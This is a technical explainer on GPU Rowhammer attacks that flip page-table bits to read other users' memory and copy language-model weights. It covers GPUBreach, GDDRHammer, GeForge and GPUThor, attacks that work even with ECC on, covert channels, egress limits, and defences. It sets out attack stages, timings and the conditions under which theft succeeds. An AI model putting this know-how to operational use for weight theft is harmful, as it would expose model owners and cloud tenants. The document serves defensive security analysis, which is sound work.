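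The card also counted the triple flip as a corrected error, so the counter cannot show whether a correction was right. After a burst of corrections, the operator should therefore reload the model as well as remove the suspicious program.

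## From flipped bits to reading another user's weights

A program that can write anywhere in a GPU's memory can also read anywhere in it. In 2026, three research teams showed that an ordinary program can gain this access by flipping a single bit in one of the GPU's page tables. One team used the method to copy the weights of language models that another program was running. A later attack gained the same access on a card with ECC switched on.

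### Why one bit is enough

Each program on a GPU uses its own memory addresses instead of the physical ones. These addresses are divided into blocks called pages, normally two megabytes each on Nvidia GPUs. The GPU looks up each page in the program's page table to find the frame, the block of physical memory that holds the data. One user's program can't read another user's weights because no entry in its page table leads to them, and only the driver, Nvidia's control software on the main processor, may change the entries.

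But the page tables take up space in GPU memory too, in the same chips as everyone's data, so hammering can flip bits in them. Each entry contains a frame number in binary. If bit $k$ of that number flips, the page moves from frame $f$ to frame

$$f' = f \pm 2^k.$$

Suppose the attacker's page 0 leads to frame 5, or 0101 in binary. If the leftmost bit flips, the entry becomes 1101, and page 0 leads to frame 13. The attacker can then read and write whatever is there.

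Usually this would be of little use, because a model with eight billion weights fills about 7,600 frames and the flip has exposed only one. But if frame 13 contains one of the attacker's own page tables, writing to page 0 changes that table. The attacker can then write an entry that maps page 1 to frame 24, which holds someone else's weights, and read page 1 to copy them. Changing the entry again exposes frame 25, and so on through the whole memory. The attacker needs no further flips, because the GPU uses the altered entries as if the driver had written them.

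### The stages of GPUBreach

*GPUBreach*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, describes an attack of this kind on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. The attack begins with a search for weak cells. The researchers hammered six banks and found 34 bits that flipped. Nine were positioned to change a frame number by a useful amount, moving the page by between 16 megabytes and 32 gigabytes. The search took about 21 hours in total. Weak cells differ from card to card, so a real attacker would have to search the victim's own GPU.

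The next stage puts a page table in memory that contains a weak cell. Nvidia's driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, but the researchers found conditions in which it mixes the two. They also found a timing signal that lets an ordinary program detect when the driver has created a new table.

The attacker then hammers the weak cell and checks where the altered entry points. In 44 per cent of 50 attempts, it pointed to a frame the attacker controlled. In the other attempts, the attacker rearranged the data and tried again. In the last stage, the attacker gets a second page table into that frame, which gives them the position described above. After the initial search, the sequence took 17 seconds on average.

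The attacker needs only permission to run ordinary GPU programs. These can take turns with the victim's program or run alongside it through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use one GPU at once.

### Copying a language model

The team tried this on 11 published language models from four families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. Each had seven or eight billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes. Copying took about 1.5 minutes.

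Weights are an easy target for this method because they stay in place while the server runs, which gives an attacker time to copy them. The team also attacked cuPQC, Nvidia's library for encryption that should resist quantum computers. A secret key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, far too briefly for a complete dump, so the attackers had to work out in advance where it would appear. They recovered the key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

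The team used the dumps only to identify each model's family, by comparing them with known models in the test described earlier, and did not turn them into working models. The test took about 15 minutes per model and picked the right family every time, although the margin was sometimes small. The Mistral models scored 0.94 out of 1 against the Llama 2 reference and 1.00 against their own. An unpublished model would have no reference to match, so this test would reveal little about it.

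Jain and colleagues showed that a model can be rebuilt from a memory dump, using dumps from their own machine. GPUBreach provides a way to dump another program's memory. Neither team did both steps, and they used different GPUs, but there is no obvious reason why the two steps would not work together.

### Two similar attacks

Two other teams presented attacks on GPU page tables at the same conference. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000s tested, whereas GPUBreach had shown flips on only one card. The number of flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte of memory hammered, so an attacker's chances depend heavily on which card the victim uses.

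Only 9.2 per cent of the flips were useful for changing a page table. An entry has 128 bits, of which only 16 were useful to the attackers, so a random flip has a 12.5 per cent chance of hitting one of them. The weak cell also has to be far enough from the memory that the attacker hammers. At the average rate of 4.65 flips per hour, an attacker would find a usable one every two or three hours. Once Hu and colleagues had chosen a suitable bit, their attack took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials and gave them access to all of the GPU's memory.

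Wan, Guo and colleagues' *GeForge* attacks the page directory, the index that the GPU uses to find the right page table. A flip there can make the GPU use a false page table written by the attacker. The paper also shows that the problem extends to consumer cards such as the RTX 3060. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gives the paper's totals as 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000.

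### From the GPU to the whole server

All three attacks can go on to take over the computer that contains the GPU. A page-table entry records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory, because GPU programs use both. An attacker who can edit the entries can therefore point them at main memory, which contains the operating system.

The standard protection is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge take over the host only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

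*GPUBreach* shows that an attacker can gain full administrator rights despite the IOMMU. The IOMMU must still let the GPU reach an area of main memory where the GPU and its driver exchange messages. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver uses values from this area without checking them. By writing false values there, they made the driver overwrite memory that the GPU itself could not reach, which gave them those rights. They assumed that the attacker already knew some addresses inside the operating system, which other attacks can reveal. The takeover corrupts the message area, so the GPU needs a reset afterwards.

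| Attack | Cards with flips | ECC | Condition for taking over the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | Off | IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | One RTX A6000 | Off | Works with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor, triple flip | One RTX A6000 | On | Works with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor, double flip | One RTX A6000 | On | IOMMU off |

An attacker does not need to compromise the host to steal the weights in the GPU, but administrator rights could also expose the model file, the key that decrypts it and the models on the server's other GPUs. This matters most when several users' containers share one operating system, because a customer who rents a complete virtual machine is already its administrator.

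### Why ECC stopped the first attacks

Nvidia's advice to turn on ECC was reasonable while flips were rare. The GPUThor researchers infer from the cards' behaviour that ECC protects each 16-byte block of memory separately. It repairs single flips, so an attacker needs at least two weak bits in the same block.

If $N$ weak bits lie at random among $M$ blocks, there are about $N^2/2$ pairs of bits, and each pair has a 1-in-$M$ chance of sharing a block. The expected number of double flips is therefore

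$$\frac{N^2}{2M}.$$

Four banks of an A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks. With the eight flips that Lin and colleagues found in 2025, the chance that two would land in the same block was about one in a million. The 379 flips that Hu and colleagues found in four banks raise that chance only to about one in 500.

*GPUThor*, presented at ACM CCS in November 2026, found far more flips than earlier GPU attacks. GDDR6 chips have a built-in defence that detects rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers hide the rows that cause flips among decoys, and earlier GPU attacks put most of their effort into the decoys. GPUThor opens the rows that cause flips up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did and still avoids the defence.

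With ECC off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of workstation card. GPUHammer had produced 16 on an A6000. Ten times as many flips give about 100 times as many double flips, and this square relationship comes close to the researchers' results.

| Card | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
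| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |

The researchers also found two triple flips, the kind that can slip past ECC, both on the A5000.

### Taking over a card with ECC on

The GPUThor team then repeated the experiment with ECC on. It could do this only on the A6000, which it owned, because the other three cards were in a cloud whose operator does not let customers turn ECC on. Four banks of the A6000 produced the 94 double flips and one triple flip described earlier.

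Both kinds of flip can lead to a takeover. The triple flip happened to fall where it could change a page-table entry in a way the attackers could use. The card treated it as an ordinary correction and kept running, so the attackers could continue as in GPUBreach. They gained administrator rights even with the IOMMU on.

Double flips are harder for an attacker to use because the card detects the error. But the card takes about ten milliseconds to stop the programs running on it, and until then the attacker's program can use the altered entry. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in usable positions.

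Ten milliseconds is too short to copy a model. At the speeds that *GPUBreach* measured on an A6000, a program could read between about 70 and 200 megabytes in that time, around 1 per cent of a 16-gigabyte model. But if the IOMMU is off, the attacker can take over the host in less than a millisecond and keep control after the GPU crashes. When someone restarts the model, the attacker could copy the weights as the server loads them.

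*GPUThor* did not use either method to copy weights. Its attack on the ECC-protected card also assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, because the attackers had to predict exactly where the driver would put their data, and another user's program would make this harder. The ECC results show that a single user can take over a machine, but they do not yet show that one customer can read another's model.

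The triple flip may also have been partly luck. By the same reasoning used for double flips, the expected number of triple flips is $N^3/6M^2$, or about 0.03 for four banks of the A6000. Either the team was lucky or weak bits cluster more than chance would suggest. However, the team hammered only four of the card's 384 banks, so an attacker with more time could search many more.

ECC still makes the attack much slower. On the A6000 with ECC off, GPUThor needed just over a minute to find a suitable bit and take control, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method. With ECC on, finding the usable double and triple flips took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. ECC no longer guarantees safety, but it is still worth leaving on.

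### What an operator would notice

With ECC off, an operator might see nothing wrong, because the card has no corrected errors to count and an attacker who only reads memory does not need to crash anything. Hammering would keep the GPU busy, but so do many legitimate jobs. GPUThor also shortens this stage from hours to less than a minute.

With ECC on, the attack leaves more evidence. The A6000 produced about 1,500 new flips an hour in GPUThor's tests with ECC off. If ECC corrected flips at a similar rate, the operator would see the error count rise by about 25 a minute. Crashes from double flips would be even more obvious.

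But the attacker can avoid most of the crashes. The four-day search identifies pairs and triples of weak bits without flipping them all at once, so it causes only single errors, which the card repairs. An operator who watches only for crashes would miss the search.

*GPUThor* reports that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. At 1,500 errors an hour, this would take only a few hours, so an operator needs to check the counter often. Hiding it from ordinary users would not stop the attack, because a GPU program also takes measurably longer to finish when the card has corrected an error.

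An operator can also monitor how often the card replaces damaged rows, but a triple flip that the card has wrongly repaired does not trigger a replacement.

### Which GPUs are at risk

All the flips in these four papers and in GPUHammer were in the GDDR6 memory of Nvidia cards from the Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. GPUThor found no flips on two such cards, the A10 (a server card with the same chip design as the A6000) and a laptop RTX 3080. It tested only a gigabyte of memory on each, so the rest could still be vulnerable.

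Newer cards have done better so far. Hu and colleagues found no flips on eight RTX 6000 cards from the next generation, Ada, which they attribute to a newer type of memory, GDDR6X. *GPUThor* also found no flips on Ada workstation cards, but appears to list their memory as GDDR6. If the memory is GDDR6, the improvement probably comes from a better built-in defence, and an attacker who learns how it works might get past it, as GPUThor did with the older defence.

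There is less evidence about the HBM in data-centre accelerators. GPUThor's researchers tested only one HBM card, the A30, an Ampere card with HBM2, and Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100. But Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips. HBM2 can therefore be vulnerable, even though none of these teams has produced flips in it on a GPU.

The latest HBM adds a layer of error correction inside the memory chips. HBM3 stores 32 check bits with every 272 bits of data, compared with eight for every 128 on the workstation cards. This should make triple flips much less useful, but it doesn't guarantee protection, since researchers have already defeated the error correction inside DDR5 chips, which recent servers use as main memory.

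According to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia's July 2025 security notice suggested that several GPU generations may be affected, including Hopper (H100) and Blackwell (B200). The researchers also tested the second half of their attack, from the GPU to the host, on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card. They could not produce real flips on these cards, so they simulated them, and this half of the attack worked on both. If someone finds flips on newer cards, much of the remaining work is already done.

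GPUs that use confidential computing or Multi-Instance GPU, Nvidia's hardware partitioning, are also untested. GPUBreach relies on unified memory, a feature that moves data between the GPU and the main processor automatically. Both modes support it, so that requirement would not stop the attack. Flipping a useful bit may still be harder in these modes because, as Lin and colleagues pointed out, they keep different customers' data in separate memory banks. Some virtual GPUs disable unified memory, which blocks this version of the attack.

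The cloud companies' public responses are limited. The GPUBreach team told Nvidia about its attack in November 2025 and later informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a $600 bounty, and Nvidia said it might update its notice. After the GPUThor team reported its results in April 2026, Nvidia asked it to keep them confidential until 25 August, when Nvidia planned to publish a new notice.

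### Keeping page tables out of reach

The easiest fix would be to change the driver so that it never places page tables near users' data. An attacker could still flip bits, but not in a page table. Both *GPUBreach* and Hu and colleagues recommend this change.

The separation has to follow the physical layout of the chips, which is not obvious from the addresses. Hu and colleagues found flips in rows whose numbers differed by as much as 15 from those they had hammered, so a gap of one or two rows, counted by number, would not be enough. An attacker might also be able to hammer page tables indirectly, by making the GPU look up addresses very rapidly. GPUBreach describes this as possible in theory but harder on GPUs than on CPUs, because GPU memory takes longer to respond.

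A driver change could also randomize where page tables are placed, so that attackers could not steer them onto weak cells. Neither measure would protect weights from damage, because the attack in GPUHammer flips bits in the weights, not the page tables.

GPUBreach also suggests disabling unified memory, or restricting the small pages it uses. The attack would then need 16 to 256 times as much memory, which is more than most GPUs have. But the change could make some transfers between processor and GPU up to 256 times slower, and it would not stop GDDRHammer, which works with the default two-megabyte pages.

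To protect the host, the driver should check every value it receives from the GPU. Turning on the IOMMU as well would block the simpler takeovers. These changes would keep an attacker out of the operating system but would not stop them from reading weights in GPU memory.

### Detecting altered entries

Another option is to attach a short integrity code to each page-table entry. The memory hardware would calculate the code from the entry and a secret key, store it with the entry, and recalculate it whenever it reads the entry. If the new code did not match the stored one, the hardware would refuse to use the entry.

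An integrity code only has to detect that something has changed, however many bits have flipped. ECC also tries to repair errors, so a triple flip can fool it. With a tag of $t$ bits, an altered entry passes the integrity check with probability about $2^{-t}$, or one in four billion for a 32-bit tag. *GPUBreach* concludes that such codes would fully stop its attack.

Researchers designed these codes for CPUs. *GPUBreach* predicts that GPUs could use them too, but they would slow the GPU down by an amount nobody has measured. Stronger error correction is an alternative, but its check bits would take up more memory than the 6 per cent that ECC already uses.

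### Counting how often each row opens

The remaining approach is to prevent the flips. In per-row activation counting, the memory chip counts how many times each row is activated. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the memory controller to pause normal work while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows.

The weak cells in Hu and colleagues' tests typically flipped after about 11,000 openings of the neighbouring rows. If the chip refreshed those cells after every 1,000 openings, for example, they would not lose enough charge to flip. Decoys would not help the attacker, because the chip counts each row's openings separately. Decoys work against current GDDR6 chips because the defence in those chips can track only a limited number of rows.

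A memory standard already describes this kind of counting, but Hu and colleagues cite studies showing that processors with DDR5 memory do not yet use the refresh command the counting needs. GPUs would need new hardware for both counting and integrity codes, so owners of existing cards have to rely on ECC, monitoring and any changes Nvidia makes to its driver.

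## What remote theft of a cloud-hosted model requires

GPUBreach copied 16 gigabytes of weights in about a minute and a half, but its attacker was already on the victim's GPU, which was a type known to be vulnerable and had ECC turned off. A thief targeting a real cloud service would have to arrange these conditions. The theft would fail unless the thief could run code on the victim's hardware, exploit a flaw that works there, leak data fast enough to copy the weights, understand the memory layout well enough to rebuild the model from raw bytes, and get the data out of the data centre.

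### Getting code onto the victim's GPU

Cloud customers can rent part of a GPU, a whole GPU or a whole machine, and the choice determines whether other customers can run code on the same GPU or machine as their model.

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the GPU while all their data stays in one memory, separated only by page tables. *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, a guide to Google Cloud's container service, calls this software-level isolation and notes that time-slicing doesn't limit how much memory each program uses. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs the programs simultaneously. Google recommends it for cooperating processes that act as a single application, and warns that its memory protection is limited. Zhang, Allen and colleagues argue that a cloud must not use MPS between customers who distrust each other, and that several published GPU attacks unrealistically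 assumed that clouds do.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the GPU's hardware into as many as seven partitions. With virtual GPUs (vGPUs), each virtual machine gets a fixed part of the memory, but the virtual machines take turns on the compute units.

| Arrangement | Compute units | GPU memory | Likely neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Used in turns | One pool, divided by page tables | The same customer's containers |
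| MPS | Used at the same time | One pool | The same customer's containers |
| MIG | Separate | Separate | The same customer at Google, strangers at some smaller clouds |
| Virtual GPU | Used in turns | A fixed part each | Possibly strangers |
| Whole GPU | One customer | One customer | Possibly strangers on the server's other GPUs |
| Whole machine | One customer | One customer | None on the machine |

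At the largest clouds, different customers share a GPU mainly through virtual GPUs. Microsoft has rented out partitioned GPUs since 2019 and describes the partition as a "strong, hardware-backed security boundary". Up to six virtual machines can share one of its Nvidia A10 cards, and Microsoft says each can reach only its own resources. In 2025, AWS introduced its first partitioned GPUs, which range from one-eighth to half of an Nvidia L4 (*Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs*).

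Google Cloud rents out between one-eighth and half of an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. It says these fractions isolate customers from one another because each fraction belongs to a separate virtual machine. A customer can also divide the same card with MIG, but then all the partitions belong to that customer's virtual machine. Time-slicing and MPS in Google's container service likewise divide a GPU among containers in one customer's cluster.

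The GPUBreach attack worked on GPUs shared through time-slicing and MPS, so Google allows these methods only within a single customer's machines. Different customers can still share a GPU this way if a smaller company rents whole GPUs and runs its own customers' containers on them. *GPUBreach* assumes this kind of arrangement. Zhang, Allen and colleagues found another case of customers sharing GPUs on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented MIG partitions to different customers.

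The partitions at the large clouds are also rather small for language models. AWS's largest partition and half of an A10 each have 12 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the 16-gigabyte models that GPUBreach copied would not fit without compression. A quarter of Google's card has 24 gigabytes and would hold one of them.

An attacker who rents a partition of a GPU also has to share that GPU with the victim. Suppose a region has 1,000 GPUs of the right type, the victim uses one, and the provider places customers at random. An attacker who rents space on 100 different GPUs has a 10 per cent chance of sharing one with the victim, and then has to recognise the victim's model among the other programs. The provider controls placement, so it can lower these odds without disclosing how.

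A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share the card with strangers, but may still share the server with them. Google's A2 machines come with one to 16 A100s, and a customer who rents one GPU may share the server with customers using the others. According to Nvidia's documentation for Microsoft's cloud, a virtual machine with a whole GPU gets direct access to it, with no partitioning. But separate GPUs can still share something an attacker can measure, as when NVLink counters leaked information between two virtual machines on a Google server.

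A customer running a large model rents whole machines. A model with 500 billion weights takes up a terabyte at two bytes per weight. Google's A4 machine has eight B200 GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each, so the model would need at least six of them, and Google doesn't sell the A4 in smaller sizes. Its A4X Max machines are "bare metal", meaning the customer controls the server directly, without Google's hypervisor. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* says the company's GB200 machines are available only in groups of 36 to 72 GPUs.

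### A flaw that works on that hardware

Sharing a GPU gives an attacker very little if the barrier between neighbours holds. Such barriers have failed before, without any flipped bits.

In early 2024, the security company Trail of Bits published *LeftoverLocals*, which described a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. A GPU program keeps the data it is working on in a small, fast area called local memory. The affected GPUs did not clear this area between programs, so an attacker could read whatever the previous program had left there. The attacking code could be less than ten lines long, and the victim had almost no way of noticing it.

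An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer card, leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time. The researchers ran a language model on it with seven billion weights, compressed to about five bits each, and collected about 2.5 megabytes of weights from each of roughly 33 layers. The total of 80 megabytes was about 2 per cent of the model. Listening for longer might not have added much, because local memory holds only what a program leaves when it finishes, and each layer's program probably leaves the same part of the weights every time.

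Eighty megabytes was still enough for the attacker to identify a public model and then download the rest of it. The attacker also captured the four-kilobyte input to the model's last layer and combined it with the public weights to recover the text of another user's chat. LeftoverLocals was therefore a weak threat to private weights, although it seriously threatened the privacy of users' conversations. Nvidia and Arm said it did not affect their GPUs. Trail of Bits suggests earlier research on memory leaks may have prompted Nvidia to deal with the problem.

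MIG has also leaked data between partitions. Zhang, Allen and colleagues tested a covert channel between them on Puzl, and it was about 99.8 per cent accurate. The channel still carried more than 25 kilobits per second while the GPU was training neural networks. They reported it to Nvidia in October 2022, and Nvidia opened a ticket but had sent no update by the time they published.

The sending program must run inside the victim's partition, where it could usually read the weights already, so the channel would mainly help a thief get the weights out of a partition with no network access.

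The 2026 Rowhammer attacks can read a neighbour's memory, but nobody has shown them working on the partitioned GPUs that the three large clouds rent. Limited tests on the A10 and the L4 produced no bit flips. Google's card uses GDDR7, a newer memory with error correction inside the chips, which will probably reduce the threat but not remove it, according to *GPUBreach*. Virtual GPUs that take turns on one card also disable unified memory, which stops GPUBreach but might not stop GDDRHammer.

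For now, the most vulnerable setup seems to be an older workstation GPU, with ECC off, that a small provider shares among containers. A model's owner can avoid this setup by asking the provider which GPU it uses, how it shares the GPU and whether ECC is on.

### A fast enough leak

The speed an attacker needs depends on how long the attack can go unnoticed. Copying 16 gigabytes in 30 days takes

$$\frac{16 \times 10^9 \times 8 \text{ bits}}{30 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}} \approx 49{,}000 \text{ bits per second.}$$

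Published channels range from much slower than this speed to much faster. The times in the table assume a single channel that runs without interruption, makes no errors and never repeats data.

| Channel | Speed | What it can carry | Time for 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateBleed over one network hop | 0.07 bits per second | Any memory the flawed program can read | About 58,000 years |
| Covert channel between MIG partitions | 31,000 bits per second | What a program in the other partition sends | About 48 days |
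| Covert channel between GPUs over NVLink | 3.95 megabytes per second | What a program on the other GPU sends | A little over an hour |
| GPUBreach memory dump | About 180 megabytes per second | Anything in GPU memory | About 1.5 minutes |

GateBleed is about 700,000 times too slow to steal the model in a month. Even if a thousand servers each leaked a different part of the model, the theft would take 58 years. Attacks of this type do sometimes become much faster. According to *GATEBLEED*, the best earlier one leaked about one bit every million seconds on the same office network, so GateBleed was 70,000 times faster. But that speedup came from a signal about 130 times larger (20,000 cycles instead of 150), and a further speedup of that kind would need another large signal, which nobody has yet found.

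THOR, which detects zero weights by timing Intel's matrix unit, leaks 76.8 bits an hour, or about one bit every 47 seconds. At that rate, just finding out which of seven billion weights are zero would take about 10,000 years without parallel attacks. Dizani and colleagues compare THOR with Hertzbleed, which leaks 10.5 bits an hour, and Collide+Power, which leaks 4.82. Both of these infer data from its effect on a processor's power use.

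Of the four channels in the table, only the memory dump is both fast and able to take data from a program that isn't cooperating.

GateBleed would need only about an hour to extract a 256-bit key. If the owner stores the model file encrypted and an attacker can get a copy, the key would let the attacker decrypt the weights. The attacker would still have to find the key's address in memory and a suitable flaw in the server's software. Operators can make this much harder by keeping the key in memory only briefly and restricting who can download the encrypted file.

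### Turning the bytes back into a model

A memory dump is a long string of numbers without labels. The thief has to know the number format and the architecture, and work out which stretch of memory belongs to which layer.

Jain and colleagues grouped neighbouring pages of the dump into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the rebuilt model gave the right output for a known input. This worked for 16 layers of a Llama model because the weights lay in long unbroken runs, which left few segments to arrange.

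Jain and colleagues' CloakLM defence scatters a model's weights, so even 64 megabytes of them consists of 32 separate pages, which have about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders. Trying every order is infeasible, but weights from the same layer tend to have similar averages and spreads, so a thief could first sort the pages into likely groups. Jain and colleagues tested only the simple method of trying orders, and their experiment's eight-hour limit would not apply to a thief who already had the memory dump at home.

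Scrambling is an even weaker barrier if the dump includes the page tables. The memory layout therefore mostly delays a thief rather than stopping one. It matters most when an attack gets only part of the memory, as LeftoverLocals did.

Splitting the model among GPUs is a harder obstacle for the thief. Serving software often gives each GPU a slice of every large matrix, so a dump from one of eight GPUs would contain part of every layer but no complete layer, and the thief would need dumps from all eight.

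### Getting the data out

Egress means data leaving a data centre or cluster. Without a limit, it hardly slows a thief. Google's A4X Max machines have up to 400 gigabits per second for general networking, which would carry a terabyte in 20 seconds. At 100 megabits per second, the same terabyte takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{10^{8} \text{ bits per second}} = 80{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 22 \text{ hours.}$$

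An operator could notice and stop a transfer of that length. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary egress limits for the secure environments that hold its model weights. It called the limits an unusual control because they turn the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender.

The advantage is smaller for smaller models. The table shows how long it would take to send three models out under different limits. The smallest is the rank-16 LoRA addition from the earlier example, which has about 8.4 million weights.

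| Limit on outgoing data | LoRA addition, 17 MB | Small model, 16 GB | Large model, 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gigabits per second | Under 0.01 seconds | 6 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 2 minutes | 36 hours | 93 days |

A text service can run under a low limit on outgoing data because text is compact. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out roughly 0.3 megabits per second, plus some overhead. At that limit, stealing a terabyte would take more than nine months, and a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' replies. A service that returns images or video needs a much higher limit, and any limit set high enough for busy periods leaves spare capacity that a thief can use the rest of the time.

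Compression weakens the defence further. If the one-bit compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated worked on the terabyte model, the file would shrink to about 63 gigabytes, which a thief could transfer in 83 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Their model was far smaller, so compressing a large model by the same ratio may reduce its ability more. The thief would also have to compress the model inside the data centre, where the extra work might attract attention.

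An egress limit also applies only to the network it covers. In an attack like GPUBreach, the weights end up in the attacker's program. If that program runs in a neighbour's virtual machine, it can send them out over the neighbour's connection, which the model's owner does not control. On Google's smallest GPU partition, that connection can carry up to 20 gigabits per second. Egress limits work best where everything on the machine belongs to the same owner, which is also where a neighbour's code is least likely to be running.

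### A small model on a shared GPU

A private model with eight billion weights takes up four gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, so a company could serve it from a quarter of an L4 GPU on AWS or a third of an A10 on Azure. Unrelated customers may be using the rest of the card, so an attacker with patience and some luck could get code onto the same GPU.

The attack would probably fail at the next step, because the Rowhammer teams have not produced bit flips on either card. But their failure doesn't prove that flips are impossible, and the A10 belongs to the same generation as the cards whose bits did flip. A working hammering method for the A10 would bring an attacker much closer to success.

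The company is much worse off on a small platform that puts several customers' containers on the same RTX A6000 with ECC off. This setup meets every published requirement: the memory layout is orderly, and the attacker can find weak cells within a day, copy the weights in seconds and send them out over their own connection. The attacker would still have to hammer a card that someone else is using, which makes steering page tables less reliable.

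Renting a whole GPU is the simplest remedy. It isn't quite enough on a server whose containers share one operating system, because an attacker who takes over the host through another GPU on the server can read the first one too. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine removes most of that risk. Customers can't use confidential computing to encrypt the link to Google's shareable GPUs, because Google does not offer confidential virtual machines with those GPUs.

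### A private fine-tune on rented hardware

Suppose instead that a company has adapted an open model with LoRA and serves it from a GPU it rents whole, so no other customer can run code on that GPU. Another customer on the same server might be able to measure traffic between GPUs, but published measurements of this kind have revealed which program is running, not the model's weights.

The secret part of this model is 17 megabytes, about a thousandth of the full model's size, and the thief can download the rest. Egress limits no longer matter, since transferring it would take only minutes even at one megabit per second. The covert channel between MIG partitions would carry it in about 70 minutes, compared with 48 days for the full model. Slow side channels remain impractical, as GateBleed would take about 60 years.

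Scrambling the memory would not help much either if the owner has merged the addition into the open model's weights. Each page of the private model would then be almost identical to one page of the public model, so a thief could match the pages directly instead of guessing their order.

The later steps are therefore easy for this model, and its safety depends almost entirely on keeping attackers off the hardware. The provider's own staff are best placed to reach it, and could tap PCIe while the weights load or copy the virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to stop them, but the cheap memory taps of 2025 exposed weaknesses in it. Whether anyone would try depends on what the fine-tune is worth. A company that fears a competitor more than its cloud provider has more reason to worry about what customers can learn from the model's answers than about hardware attacks.

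### A frontier model on dedicated machines

For the most valuable models, nearly every requirement is hard to meet. The service occupies whole machines, so no other customer shares the GPU. The accelerators use HBM, in which none of the GPU Rowhammer teams has produced a bit flip. The thief would need to read the memory of every GPU that holds part of the model, and a terabyte of weights is large enough for an egress limit to matter.

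It is unclear whether an attack could come through the connections between machines. Google joins 72 GPUs in 18 four-GPU machines into one NVLink domain, a group whose GPUs can exchange data directly. Jain and colleagues list another customer's GPU in the same domain as a possible source of attack, but they did not demonstrate one. Customers can avoid the problem by renting the whole domain. Otherwise, they have to trust the provider's configuration of the switches.

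An attacker who breaks into the serving software has little use for a hardware attack such as Rowhammer, because that software can already read the weights. A hardware flaw would help only someone who had compromised a less privileged program on the same machine, such as a monitoring tool without access to the model.

The number of places that hold the weights matters more. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, argues that Anthropic sends its weights to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, based on the regions where Amazon offers Claude. If so, the staff of three other companies run the buildings and the hosts. A provider also has to send a terabyte of weights to each new site, so at least one route has to carry the whole model at a reasonable speed, and an egress limit on the serving machines does not cover that route.

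According to Anthropic's 2025 report on these protections, they defend the weights against non-state attackers. The company's policy at the time also put sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, outside the standard's scope. A state that could place someone in a data centre would have physical access, so it could use PCIe taps and memory interposers, which remote attackers cannot use.

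### Routes that need no hardware flaw

RAND's 2024 study of weight security describes 38 ways to attack a model's weights, most of which need no hardware flaw. An attacker who exploits a software isolation flaw can escape from a container or take over the host, then read the weights at full speed. Jain and colleagues cite the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor, malicious code in a common compression tool that could have given outsiders access to many servers. An insider with permission to handle the weights needs only a way to get them out. Anthropic's measures after the RAND study address these routes. Besides the egress limits, the company requires two people to authorise access to weights and lets staff computers run only approved programs. An attacker can also train another model to imitate the original's answers, which takes enough queries and computing power but no access to the machine. An egress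 limit cannot stop this because the answers are what the company sells, though the copy may fall well short of the original. For someone who wants the exact weights of a frontier model, a stolen password or a bribed administrator is a more plausible start than a flipped bit. On a poorly configured shared GPU, however, the hardware attack may be easier.
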